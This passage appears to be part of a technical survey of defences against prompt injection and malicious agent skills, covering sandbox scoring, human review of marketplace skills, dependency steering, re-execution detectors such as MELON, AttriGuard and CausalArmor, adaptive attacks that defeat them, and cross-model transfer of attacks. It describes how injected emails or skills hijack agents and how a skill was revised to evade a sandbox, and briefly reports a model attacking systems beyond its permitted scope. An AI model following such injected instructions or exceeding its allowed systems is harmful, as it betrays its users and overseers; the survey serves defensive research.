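The paper doesn't state how C determines the bonus, so the final score could be 92.4, 97.4 or 100, all far above the threshold. If the unsupported remark about passwords were the only evidence, the skill would score 25, which is below the threshold.

If the minimum of 85 applies at every severity, a blocked medium-severity instruction would oddly score higher (85) than the same action would if the sandbox observed it happening (70). The designers describe the score as a rule of thumb, not a probability, and didn't test how much the results depend on the chosen numbers.

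### From the score to a verdict

A group of language models makes the final decision. A planner assigns questions to smaller models, and an evaluator weighs their answers together with the static alerts, the sandbox evidence and the skill's stated purpose. A high score can be enough to judge the skill malicious, but a low one doesn't clear it.

This led to a false alarm for a harmless research tool. Its score was only 27.5, which is what two patterns capped at 25 would produce without a bonus (25 + 0.1 × 25). The report listed the tool's installation command as harmless in one finding and as an attack in another. The evaluator also classified the tool's use of an API key as theft, although the tool needed the key to work. The final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92.

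### What the sandbox evidence added

The designers tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they hadn't used to tune it. They changed the evidence given to the language models but kept the models the same.

| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skill's content | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Content and static alerts | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
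| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence made by far the largest difference, removing most of the false alarms and raising the number of malicious skills caught. Adding static alerts to it caught five more malicious skills without adding false alarms. Each skill had only one sandbox run and the reasoning was not repeated, so the gain of five could be partly chance.

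The improvement may not come entirely from running the skills. Claude Opus 4.8 read each skill in the sandbox and wrote down instructions it considered unsafe, so the "sandbox evidence" includes a capable model's reading of the text. The evaluator was a different model, Qwen3.5 122B. To separate the two effects, the designers would have to give the evaluator only Claude's comments or only the logs.

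The comparison with Cisco's scanner is even harder to interpret. Cisco's version with a language model also caught 68 malicious skills, but it flagged 40 harmless ones, compared with the new system's five. It used Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model than the evaluator, and had neither sandbox evidence nor the extra reference material that the new system could search. The designers say the comparison doesn't show whether their design or the stronger models reduced the false alarms.

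### Human review of 762 skills

Liu and colleagues used static analysis and test runs to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates and then to 762 that set off alarms, but they left the final decision to people. A skill set off an alarm if it sent out fake credentials, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights.

Two researchers separately reviewed each of the 762 flagged skills, reading the logs, inspecting the code and comparing the skill's behaviour with its documentation. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated the case as at least probable. This left 157 skills, about one in five.

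Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do security-related work, such as password managers, diagnostic programs and tools for testing a company's defences. A password manager has to read passwords, so only its purpose distinguishes it from a program that steals them. A smaller number of the 605 contained unfinished or inactive code that did nothing harmful during the run.

Liu and colleagues also report 99.6% precision for the whole detection process on a separate set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. That figure doesn't cover the sandbox's alarms on marketplace skills, and most of those alarms were false.

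The two reviewers' consistency is less clear. The paper reports 94.5% agreement and nine disagreements, which would fit a total of about 164 skills but not 762. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after their own review, which supports the verdicts, though the researchers had already told them the skills were malicious.

The absence of a malicious verdict is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and found 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't activated within the 60-second limit. An inactive trigger means the run left part of the skill untested, though it doesn't prove the skill is malicious.

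### Answers that mislead without a tool call

Suppose a user asks for a summary of suppliers' offers, and one supplier's email gets the agent to leave out a cheaper competitor. The agent reads the mailbox and writes an answer, as it would in a normal run, so the trace contains no unusual tool call. No private data leaves the company either.

Sequeira and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from Agent-Sentry because there is no action to block. Dongol's three properties don't cover it either. They compare what the attacker sees and which tool calls the agent makes, so they don't detect changes to a summary that only the user sees.

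A person could find the omission by reading the original emails, but that would defeat the purpose of asking for a summary. A language model could compare the answer with the emails, though it would have to read the attacker's text and decide whether the omission was reasonable. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission alone is poor evidence of an attack.

### Skills that recommend an attacker's package

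Biased advice is easier to measure when the attacker wants the agent to name a particular product. *Trust Me, Import This* studies what it calls dependency steering, in which skills steer a coding agent towards a software package the attacker has chosen. The user asks for ordinary code, and the agent includes the package in the program or recommends installing it. If the package is malicious, the damage comes later, when someone installs it.

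The researchers measured how often this worked. For a skill S and a set Q of ordinary programming requests, the rate is

THR(S) = (1/|Q|) · Σ P(the attacker's package is among those the agent names for request q)

where the sum runs over every request q in Q. On requests based on long-popular packages, the rate ranged from 35% to 100% across five models. All five were small open-weight models that are now old, so current agents could be more or less susceptible.

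A trace of such a run looks normal, because coding agents often name packages. A data-flow rule wouldn't flag it, because no data is stolen. A rule against untrusted software might help if the agent installed the package during the test, but not if the rule allowed everything in the public registry where the attacker had published it. Comparing the run with what an agent that never obeys untrusted content would do doesn't work well either, because users install skills for the agent to follow.

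The researchers tested one malicious skill for each of the five models against several detectors. Cisco's scanner and another static scanner missed all five, while a third scanner rated them low risk. Of four tools that use language models or agents, one caught all five and the other three caught none. The search that created the skills rewarded only success and had its concealment settings turned off, so most of these tools apparently missed skills that nobody had optimised to avoid detection.

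SandyClaw, Permiso's commercial sandbox, flagged all five as malicious, which is better than expected given the nature of the attack. This result may not have come from observing behaviour, because the packages in the experiment were harmless and SandyClaw couldn't have observed one doing damage. The researchers say SandyClaw's language-model component may have helped. They report no results for harmless skills, so its false-positive rate in this test is unknown.

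The researchers then revised one skill using the reasons SandyClaw gave for flagging it. SandyClaw's verdict fell from malicious to suspicious, and its assessment of the run changed to benign. The revised skill still steered the agent in 65.52% of requests, down from 89.66%. They tried this with only one model and one package. A company that sends every suspicious skill to a reviewer might still catch it, but the reviewer would have to find the problem without any harmful behaviour in the trace.

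That reviewer can check the package name, because the attack stopped working when the researchers removed or heavily obscured the name in their skills. But a recommendation for a package that doesn't exist isn't proof of malice, because models also invent package names by accident. With ordinary skills, the five models did this in 0% to 32% of requests, depending on the model and request type. Finding the package in a public registry doesn't prove it's safe either, since the attacker may have put it there.

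## Re-running a model to find out what caused an action

A trace can show that an agent forwarded a folder, but not whether the user's request or a stranger's email led it to do so. A tester can find out by re-execution, which means running the agent's step again with one input changed and checking whether the action changes. The test needs only the tool call that the model proposes, and the call never has to run, so the tester doesn't need decoy files, a monitored operating system or a network.

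### A task with a known answer

The simplest methods run a model on the suspect text without the rest of the agent's work. Known-answer detection gives the model a trivial task, such as repeating a random string of seven letters, and puts the suspect text after it. If the string is missing from the output, something in the text has probably drawn the model away from its task. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, write the rule as

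flag x if k ∉ g(s(k) ‖ x)

Here g is the test model, s(k) is the instruction to repeat the string k, x is the suspect text, and ‖ means that one text follows the other.

An ordinary model makes many mistakes on this test. It may repeat the string despite an injection, or fail to repeat it when the text is harmless. DataSentinel refines the method by training the test model to be easier to hijack, so that it fails to repeat the string whenever the text contains a competing instruction. Its accuracy was close to perfect against the attacks known at the time.

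Choudhary and colleagues found a weakness in the design. The string stops being secret when the test begins, because it is then in the same prompt as the attacker's text. The method also depends on the model obeying that text, so an attacker who knows the form of the test can write content that leads the test model to give the expected answer but leads the real agent to do something else.

Suppose that, with probability ε₁, the test model keeps doing its own task despite an injection, and with probability ε₂ it follows the injection. The detector misses an ordinary attack only in the first case, but it misses an attack designed to evade the test in both cases, with probability ε₁ + ε₂. Making the model easier to hijack lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂.

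Choudhary and colleagues tried such an attack on DataSentinel with seven types of injected task. DataSentinel detected between 1.3% and 12.7% of the attacks for six of them, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which had been part of its training. Against older attacks, the special training improved detection by only about 1% over the untrained model.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke DataSentinel another way, by training a model to write text that redefined the agent's task instead of openly replacing it. This text got past the detector in every case they tried.

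DataSentinel does little against fixed attacks on agents either. When He and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, it reduced the average attack success rate by only about three percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and four with Llama 3.3 70B. The note about the contracts folder suggests a possible reason. It describes a procedure for assistants with access to a mailbox, so a test model that has no mailbox and is asked to repeat a string can easily do so and ignore the procedure.

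### Watching for a tool call

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a test closer to the agent's real situation. Its CheckTool module shows a model a tool's output and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the output goes to the agent. If it does, CheckTool either rejects the output or has the model remove whatever prompted the call.

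They combined CheckTool with a second module that extracts only the data the agent needs, such as a date or an address, and checks its format. Together, the two modules kept average attack success on AgentDojo below 1% for gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. The tests used fixed attacks, and the extraction step alone would remove many injections, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool-call check works by itself.

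The check can also produce false positives. CheckTool rejects or edits text that triggers a tool call when a model reads it in isolation, even though the same text may have no effect on an agent carrying out a user's request.

### How MELON hides the user's request

MELON compares the test run with what the agent is actually about to do. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend much on what its user asked for. As before, T is the user's task, the As are the agent's actions and the Os are the results its tools returned. If an injection in those results has taken over by step t, then

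P(Aₜ | T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁) ≈ P(Aₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

In other words, the agent's next action is about as likely without the user's task as with it. In normal work, the task makes a large difference:

P(Aₜ | T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁) ≫ P(Aₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

MELON runs the model twice at each step. In the original run, the agent works as usual. The masked run receives all the tool results so far, joined into one text, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the tool results probably caused it.

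In the masked run, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral task, which is to follow any instructions in the text and then summarise it as though it came from a file. Deleting the request without replacing it doesn't work well, because a model that sees only tool results may treat them as a pattern to continue and make up plausible calls. With the neutral task, harmless text should lead to a summary with no tool calls, while an injection should lead to the call the attacker wants.

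The two runs may also reach that call at different times. The masked run has no other task, so it may carry out the attacker's task immediately, while the original run finishes some of the user's work first. MELON therefore caches every call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them.

To compare two calls, MELON turns each into a short description, and an embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between a call c from the original run and a cached call h is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

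sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

where φ is the embedding model. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call runs. For an email, the description includes only the recipients, because two runs that obey the same injection may write different messages. For a payment, it includes the recipient and the amount.

### The contracts email under MELON

Suppose again that the user asks for a summary of the day's unread email, and the agent reads the mailbox and proposes to forward the contracts folder to the archive address. In the masked run, the model receives the same messages as a file to summarise, follows the procedure in them and proposes the same forward. The two calls match, so MELON stops the agent.

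Now suppose the agent ignores the note in the original run and writes the summary. In the masked run, it still proposes to forward the folder. If MELON treated any call in the masked run as an attack, it would stop the agent, and the user would lose a correct summary because of an attack that had already failed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues therefore require a matching call in the original run.

MELON does worse when the procedure is genuine and the user has asked the agent to work through the office manager's requests. The agent forwards the folder in the original run because the user wants it to, and in the masked run because the note contains an instruction. Since the calls match, MELON blocks legitimate work.

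With GPT-4o as the agent, Zhu, Yang and colleagues found nine false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from outside, for example by paying a bill or completing a to-do list on a web page. They argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. That is reasonable for a web page that strangers can edit, but the agent still won't pay a bill that the user wants paid.

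### What MELON misses

Looking only at tool calls improves MELON's basic comparison more than any other refinement. In tests with GPT-4o and injections that posed as an important message from the user, 51.03% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.95% succeeded against the full system. The rate rose to 1.75% without the cache, 2.70% when the masked run had no neutral task, and 17.33% when MELON compared the model's whole response instead of only its tool calls. Varying the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made almost no difference.

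Zhu, Yang and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed with GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted to influence the agent's answer, for instance to persuade the user to buy something expensive, so there was no harmful tool call to match. In another ten, the masked run fetched information that the original run already had, and the calls differed. In the remaining eight, the agent had made up a fact or a tool.

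The paper's subtitle describes MELON as "provable", but the guarantee is for an extended version that uses n masked runs with different neutral jobs and averages their similarity scores. If attacks have an expected score of μ, which is above the threshold θ, the chance of missing one is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 masked runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, this comes to about 0.03%. The formula assumes that the masked runs make their errors independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text each time. It also takes μ as given, but an attacker who finds text that masked runs tend to ignore can push μ below the threshold, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

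### How AttriGuard weakens the text

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and changes the untrusted content. He and colleagues reason that in normal work the request supplies the reason for an action, while outside content supplies facts such as a date or an address. An injection has to supply the reason as well. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call c as

CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁰(c)

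Here pₜ(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call in its real context, and pₜ⁰(c) is the probability in an imaginary context where the tool results still provide their facts but no longer steer the agent. In an invented example, removing the steering lowers the chance of forwarding the contracts from 60% to 0.6%, so the control effect is log 100, or about 4.6. If the chance of opening the next message falls only from 90% to 80%, the control effect is about 0.1.

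AttriGuard can't calculate the control effect directly. Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities, and nobody knows how to remove all the steering from a text and keep all its facts. It uses an approximation instead:

1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls.
2. An auxiliary model, GPT-4.1-mini in most of the tests, rewrites the latest tool results to weaken their influence. AttriGuard has already rewritten the earlier ones.
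3. A "shadow" run gives the agent's model the user's request, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten results. The model proposes its next action again.
4. AttriGuard checks whether each original call survives in the shadow run. Calls that survive go ahead. For any other call, the agent receives an empty result with a warning to keep to the user's task, and then continues working.

The past actions have to stay fixed because two free runs of the same agent soon take different actions. One run might read the messages in a different order, for example, and AttriGuard would then find differences that had nothing to do with an injection. The rewriting also has to be the same whatever call the agent has proposed. To remove only the phrases that led to a particular call, the auxiliary model would already need the cause of that call, which the test is meant to identify.

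### Rewriting the note and testing the call

The rewriting has three levels, and each includes the ones before it. Level 1 turns structured data, such as labelled fields or text in the format of a function call, into ordinary sentences. Level 2 turns anything addressed to the reader into a third-person report. Level 3 weakens the text's reasons for acting, so a payment described as necessary becomes one that is relevant according to the text.

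At level 2, the model in the shadow run would read that a note describes a procedure in which assistants forward the contracts folder to an archive address. At level 3, it would no longer read that the month-end deadline makes this necessary. The facts remain, so the summary can still mention the procedure, but the text is less likely to make the agent act.

The survival test first checks whether the shadow run uses the same tool as the original call. If it doesn't, the call fails. If it does and the details match, apart from formatting, the call passes. If the details differ, an LLM judge receives the user's task, the original call and the shadow run's versions of it, and decides whether the call is consistent with the task.

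If the user has asked only for a summary, the agent has little reason to forward anything in the shadow run, so the forwarding call should fail the test for lack of a matching tool. If the user has asked the agent to work through the office manager's requests, that gives the agent a reason to forward the folder in the shadow run too, and the call should pass. AttriGuard would therefore allow the genuine procedure that MELON blocks. It would also allow a forged note in the same situation, because the test doesn't check who wrote the note.

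MELON and AttriGuard therefore draw opposite conclusions from a call that appears in both runs. MELON treats it as a sign of attack because the re-run hides the user's request, while AttriGuard treats it as a sign that the user's task supports the call because the re-run keeps the request and weakens the content.

| Method | What the test run reads | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | A trivial task and the suspect text | The answer is missing |
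| CheckTool | The tool's output | Any tool call |
| MELON | A neutral job and all the tool results | A call that matches the agent's |
| AttriGuard | The user's request, past actions and rewritten tool results | The agent's call disappears |

### What AttriGuard leaves out

He and colleagues exclude two situations from their defence. The first is harm done entirely through text, such as the biased paper review, because AttriGuard tests only tool calls. The second is full delegation, in which the user lets the content decide the thing the attacker wants to control. If a user tells an agent to complete every item in a file that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item.

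A user may let untrusted content decide only part of an action. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English or Bob if it isn't. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but an attacker who wants the agent to email Carol needs influence that the user never gave to the page, and AttriGuard should detect that influence.

He and his colleagues excluded four of AgentDojo's user tasks and 62 of its 944 combinations of a user task and an attack. This affects the test results. The remaining cases may suit the method better than a real mailbox would, since people ask assistants to deal with whatever their colleagues have requested.

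### Results against fixed attacks

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard (at level 2), MELON and DataSentinel on the same tasks and attacks as the text-based defences. "Tasks completed" again refers to runs without an attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success | Llama 3.3 70B: tasks completed | Llama 3.3 70B: attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 59.8% | 15.5% |
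| DataSentinel | 51.1% | 14.0% | 53.3% | 11.8% |
| MELON | 54.3% | 0.26% | 54.3% | 10.5% |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 54.3% | 0% |

AttriGuard stopped every attack on both models. Its higher completion rate on Gemini amounts to nine more tasks out of 92, and may be partly due to an extra instruction that tells the agent when to make its calls. With AttriGuard, the Llama agent completed five fewer tasks than it did undefended. The largest loss was in travel planning, where tasks can take up to 18 tool calls and the shadow run can differ for harmless reasons at each one.

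Under attack, the Gemini agent completed 52.3% of users' tasks with AttriGuard and 34.7% with MELON. MELON ends the run when it detects an attack, while AttriGuard blocks one call and lets the agent continue.

MELON's result on Llama is much worse than the 1.27% average that its designers reported for the same model. The two teams used partly different attacks, but their results also differ on an attack they both used. Messages posing as a note from the user succeeded 0.8% of the time in the designers' test and 15.2% in the later one. The reason isn't clear, but differences in how each team set up Llama's tool use could have had a large effect, because MELON catches an attack only when the masked run reproduces the attacker's call.

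He and colleagues also changed one part of AttriGuard at a time, using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The attack was an injection that was written as if it came from the user and specified the details of the tool call.

| Version | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Default (level 2) | 70.6% | 0% |
| Level 1 | 76.5% | 12.2% |
| Level 3 | 67.6% | 0% |
| Identical calls only, no LLM judge | 64.7% | 0% |
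| No instruction to make independent calls together | 67.6% | 0.4% |
| Agent works directly from the rewritten text | 61.8% | 0% |

Turning the text into a third-person report, which is the difference between levels 1 and 2, has the largest effect on security. The last row shows why AttriGuard uses two runs. If the agent worked only from the rewritten text, it would be just as safe but would lose details it needs for its tasks. However, the completion rates are consistent with a test of only 34 tasks, so several of these differences amount to one or two tasks.

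### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Fixed attacks make MELON look far stronger than it is. When He and colleagues ran their adaptive test on MELON with Gemini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 82%, and it reached 90% when the attacker had 500 attempts per case instead of 200. The text-based defences did better in the same test, with attack success rates of 30% to 56%.

Nasr and colleagues got similar results for MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with it.

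MELON is vulnerable because the attacker needs only a text that works in the original run and does nothing in the masked one. The two runs have very different instructions, so a text can affect them differently in many ways, and the search that used no information about MELON found some by chance. To get past AttriGuard, a text has to lead to the same call in two runs that share the user's request, even after an auxiliary model has rewritten it.

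In He and colleagues' test, attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini made no difference. Every successful attack aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, and an agent gathering information might reasonably open it without any pressure. For example, opening a linked page could pass as part of summarising email, but forwarding a contracts folder could not.

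The 6.6% figure is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. For this test, He and colleagues also switched AttriGuard from its default level 2 to level 3, so the result doesn't show how well level 2 resists adaptive attacks. They attacked their own defence with an automated search. When Nasr and colleagues compared methods on a selection of scenarios and defences, such a search succeeded in 69% of them, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Skilled people might therefore find attacks on AttriGuard that the search missed.

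### Removing one passage at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence with probabilities instead of waiting for a call to appear or disappear. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending a message or changing a file, CausalArmor removes the user's request and each tool result in turn. For each removed part X, it calculates

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

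where Y is the proposed action, C is the full context and |Y| is the action's length in tokens. A passage is suspect if its Δ is higher than that of the user's request. In the email example, removing the note would make forwarding the folder much less likely, while removing the request for a summary would hardly matter, so CausalArmor would flag the note.

Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so CausalArmor calculates them with a smaller open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, in place of the agent. When CausalArmor flags a passage, another model removes the instructions from it and the agent tries again. CausalArmor also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the passage, because reasoning in favor of the attacker's task may lead the agent to propose it again. Attack success on AgentDojo averaged 0.29% across the models and attacks tested, or 1.75% with the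 reasoning left in place.

Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model follows a customer-service conversation and plants instructions in the product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacks adapted to the conversation, but attacks that also adapted to CausalArmor would be a harder test.

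Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction across several passages. If two emails describe the same archive procedure, removing either one leaves the other in place, so each may appear to have little influence.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also change its internal state instead of its input. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) paired similar AgentDojo runs, one in which an injection had succeeded and one in which it had failed. Copying part of the internal state from the successful attacks into the failed ones made 65.4% of the failed ones succeed. Copying in the other direction reduced the success rate of the originally successful attacks to 15.2%. This is unusually direct evidence of cause, but the experiments used small, older models and mostly fixed attacks.

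### Influence without permission

An action can depend heavily on outside content and still be exactly what the user asked for. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the user doesn't provide the account number, the agent has to look it up, and the result determines where the money goes.

They built 24 cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one such detail changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. They scored each case with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Moving the detail made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. On average, this changed the score more than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did.

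No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. At CausalArmor's default setting, the Llama scores flagged 62.5% of authorised actions and 75.0% of unauthorised ones. A threshold that avoided every false alarm caught only 25.0% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. False alarms do less damage in CausalArmor than in MELON, because CausalArmor cleans the passage and tries again instead of stopping the run. But they could be common wherever users leave agents to look things up.

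Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard's survival test on 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised calls. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard's LLM judge did distinguish between them, blocking 66% of the authorised calls that reached it and 85% of the unauthorised ones. But AttriGuard let 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls through without sending them to the judge, because the shadow run had produced identical calls.

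AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents work through 14 complete tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. AttriGuard also blocked nine legitimate calls, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks.

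These runs exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. If every result in a batch of tool calls came back empty after a block, AttriGuard could skip its check on the next batch. Of 168 consequential calls in the protected runs, 18 went ahead unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised result.

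## How well a sandbox run predicts a real one

Suppose a test agent reads the email about the contracts folder, writes its summary and forwards nothing. This shows the security team what one agent did under one set of conditions. How well it predicts what the team's own agent will do with the same email tomorrow depends on the test's fidelity, meaning how closely the sandbox run matches real use.

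### What has to match

At least seven things affect whether a clean run means the content is safe. In this table, a false alarm is a test showing harm that wouldn't occur in real use.

| Condition | How a mismatch hides harm | How a mismatch causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The test model ignores an instruction that the live model would follow | The test model follows one that the live model would ignore |
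| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The test prompt has a warning that the live prompt lacks | The live prompt has a warning that the test prompt lacks |
| Tools | The attack needs a tool that the test agent doesn't have | The test agent has a tool that the live agent doesn't |
| User's task | The agent never reaches the harmful part | The agent acts on content that no real request would lead it to act on |
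| Stored data | The sandbox contains nothing the attacker wants | The agent finds a decoy in a place where the user keeps no secrets |
| Outside services | The attack stops because a server or key is missing | A harmless program can't reach its usual server and tries an unfamiliar one |
| Chance | The agent happens not to follow the attack this time | The agent makes a rare mistake that the content didn't cause |

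A company testing its own email agent can copy the model, system prompt and tools exactly, but it can't know what each user will ask for and controls few of the outside services the agent uses. A skill marketplace has more trouble reproducing real conditions because its customers use many different agents.

Even an exact copy of an agent can behave differently at another point in a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an experiment on a recorded run in which the model Claude Mythos 5 was attacking outside systems during a hacking exercise. The researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, then let it continue. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The experiment involved no prompt injection, but it is a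 reason to doubt that an agent reading a suspect email in a fresh session will respond as it would after hours of work.

### Why SkillDetonate missed some real skills

SkillDetonate, the sandbox that follows stolen data with markers, missed about 77 of the 622 real malicious skills in their original form. Ji and colleagues looked for the cause of every miss, including those on disguised copies, and found three:

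- In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so the sandbox had no harmful behaviour to record.
- Some skills needed a working server, an API key or an account that the sandbox didn't provide. Without it, they did nothing and gave no sign that anything was wrong.
- A few skills were still running at the 900-second limit.

Ji and colleagues describe the missing services and the time limit as engineering problems that more work on the sandbox could fix. They consider the unfollowed instructions the deepest open problem. This is a failure of path coverage, meaning the test didn't try every course of action the content could lead to.

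SkillDetonate runs a skill in a single agent session, so the analysis can't distinguish instructions the agent would always ignore from those it ignored by chance. Another run might catch an instruction ignored by chance, but catching one the agent always ignores would require a different agent or task. Neither kind of miss shows that the skill is safe for users, because their agents may run on a more compliant model.

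A sandbox result describes the content and its surroundings on the day of the test, so it can go out of date. For example, if an attacker's server has shut down, a skill can't send stolen data there, and its sandbox run will look clean. That result is accurate only while the server stays down.

### How far attacks carry from one model to another

Testers often use a different model from the one that will read the content, because it is cheaper or because they don't know what users will run. The best evidence on how much accuracy this loses comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, all now old, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and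 gave the user no hint of it.

The organisers then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They ran only 2,449 of these on models that couldn't process images, including both versions of Kimi K2.

| Model reading the attack | Attacks that worked |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without extended reasoning | 35% |
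| Kimi K2, with extended reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

A tester who used Gemini 3 Pro to protect users of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed many working attacks. The gap between the two models is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the set included attacks that had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none that contestants had developed against Gemini 3 Pro. The Kimi K2 results show that a setting can matter even when the model stays the same.

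Attacks carried over between models much better in one direction than the other. None of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same tendency in an earlier competition. It also reports that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, which makes a close relative of the live model a sensible substitute, though it may still be a poor one. Of the attacks taken from other models, only those that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time.

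These figures understate how often a sandbox would detect harmful behaviour. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a failure if the agent carried out the harmful action but mentioned it in its answer. A sandbox that records tool calls would still have detected the action.

Contestants could also see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. As He and colleagues point out, a realistic attacker sees neither the user's task nor the agent's responses, and so has to write attacks that work across many tasks and systems. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A substitute model has the best chance of revealing attacks like these, whereas an attack tailored to one company's agent may work nowhere else.

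### Choosing a cautious or an obedient test agent

A sandbox detects an injection only when the test agent follows it, so an agent that resists injections is safer to use but a poor detector. With one run per attack, Claude Opus 4.5 would have exposed about 67 of the 2,679 attacks in the competition set, while Qwen3 VL would have exposed more than 1,400.

Ji and colleagues suggest training a "force-execution agent" that reliably follows every instruction in a skill. This would address SkillDetonate's largest group of misses, but it would also flag content that the live agent would ignore. If the live agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, that would include nearly everything that worked only on weaker models.

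A test model that is easier to fool than the real agent can answer some questions but not others. A skill that steals passwords only from careless agents is still malware, so a marketplace can remove it without harming anyone honest. But a company trying to find out which of 500 suspicious emails endangered its own agent would learn little from a model that obeys them all.

An obedient agent causes a worse problem with harmless content. If it is trained to follow every instruction, it might forward the contracts folder after reading the security manual that quotes the note about it. The test would then wrongly flag the manual, as text classifiers do with quoted attacks. An obedient agent is better suited to testing skills, because users install skills for the agent to follow.

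An obedient agent also misses some attacks. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 failed between 19% and 56% of the time on models that were easier to hijack overall. DataSentinel also uses a model trained to be easily hijacked, and attackers used that obedience to make it give the safe answer. A tester could run both an obedient agent and a copy of the live agent, and keep the results separate. Harm from the obedient agent would be evidence of harmful instructions in the content, while harm from the copy would be evidence of present danger.

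### How many runs are enough

A model's actions are partly random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, but even there a single re-run could miss a large share of the attacks known to work.

The formula for web pages that attack only some of their visitors applies here too. If a payload fires in a share p of runs, the probability that n independent runs show it at least once is

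1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a payload has a 20% chance of firing in each run, a tester who does 14 independent runs has a more than 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once, because the chance that it never fires is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

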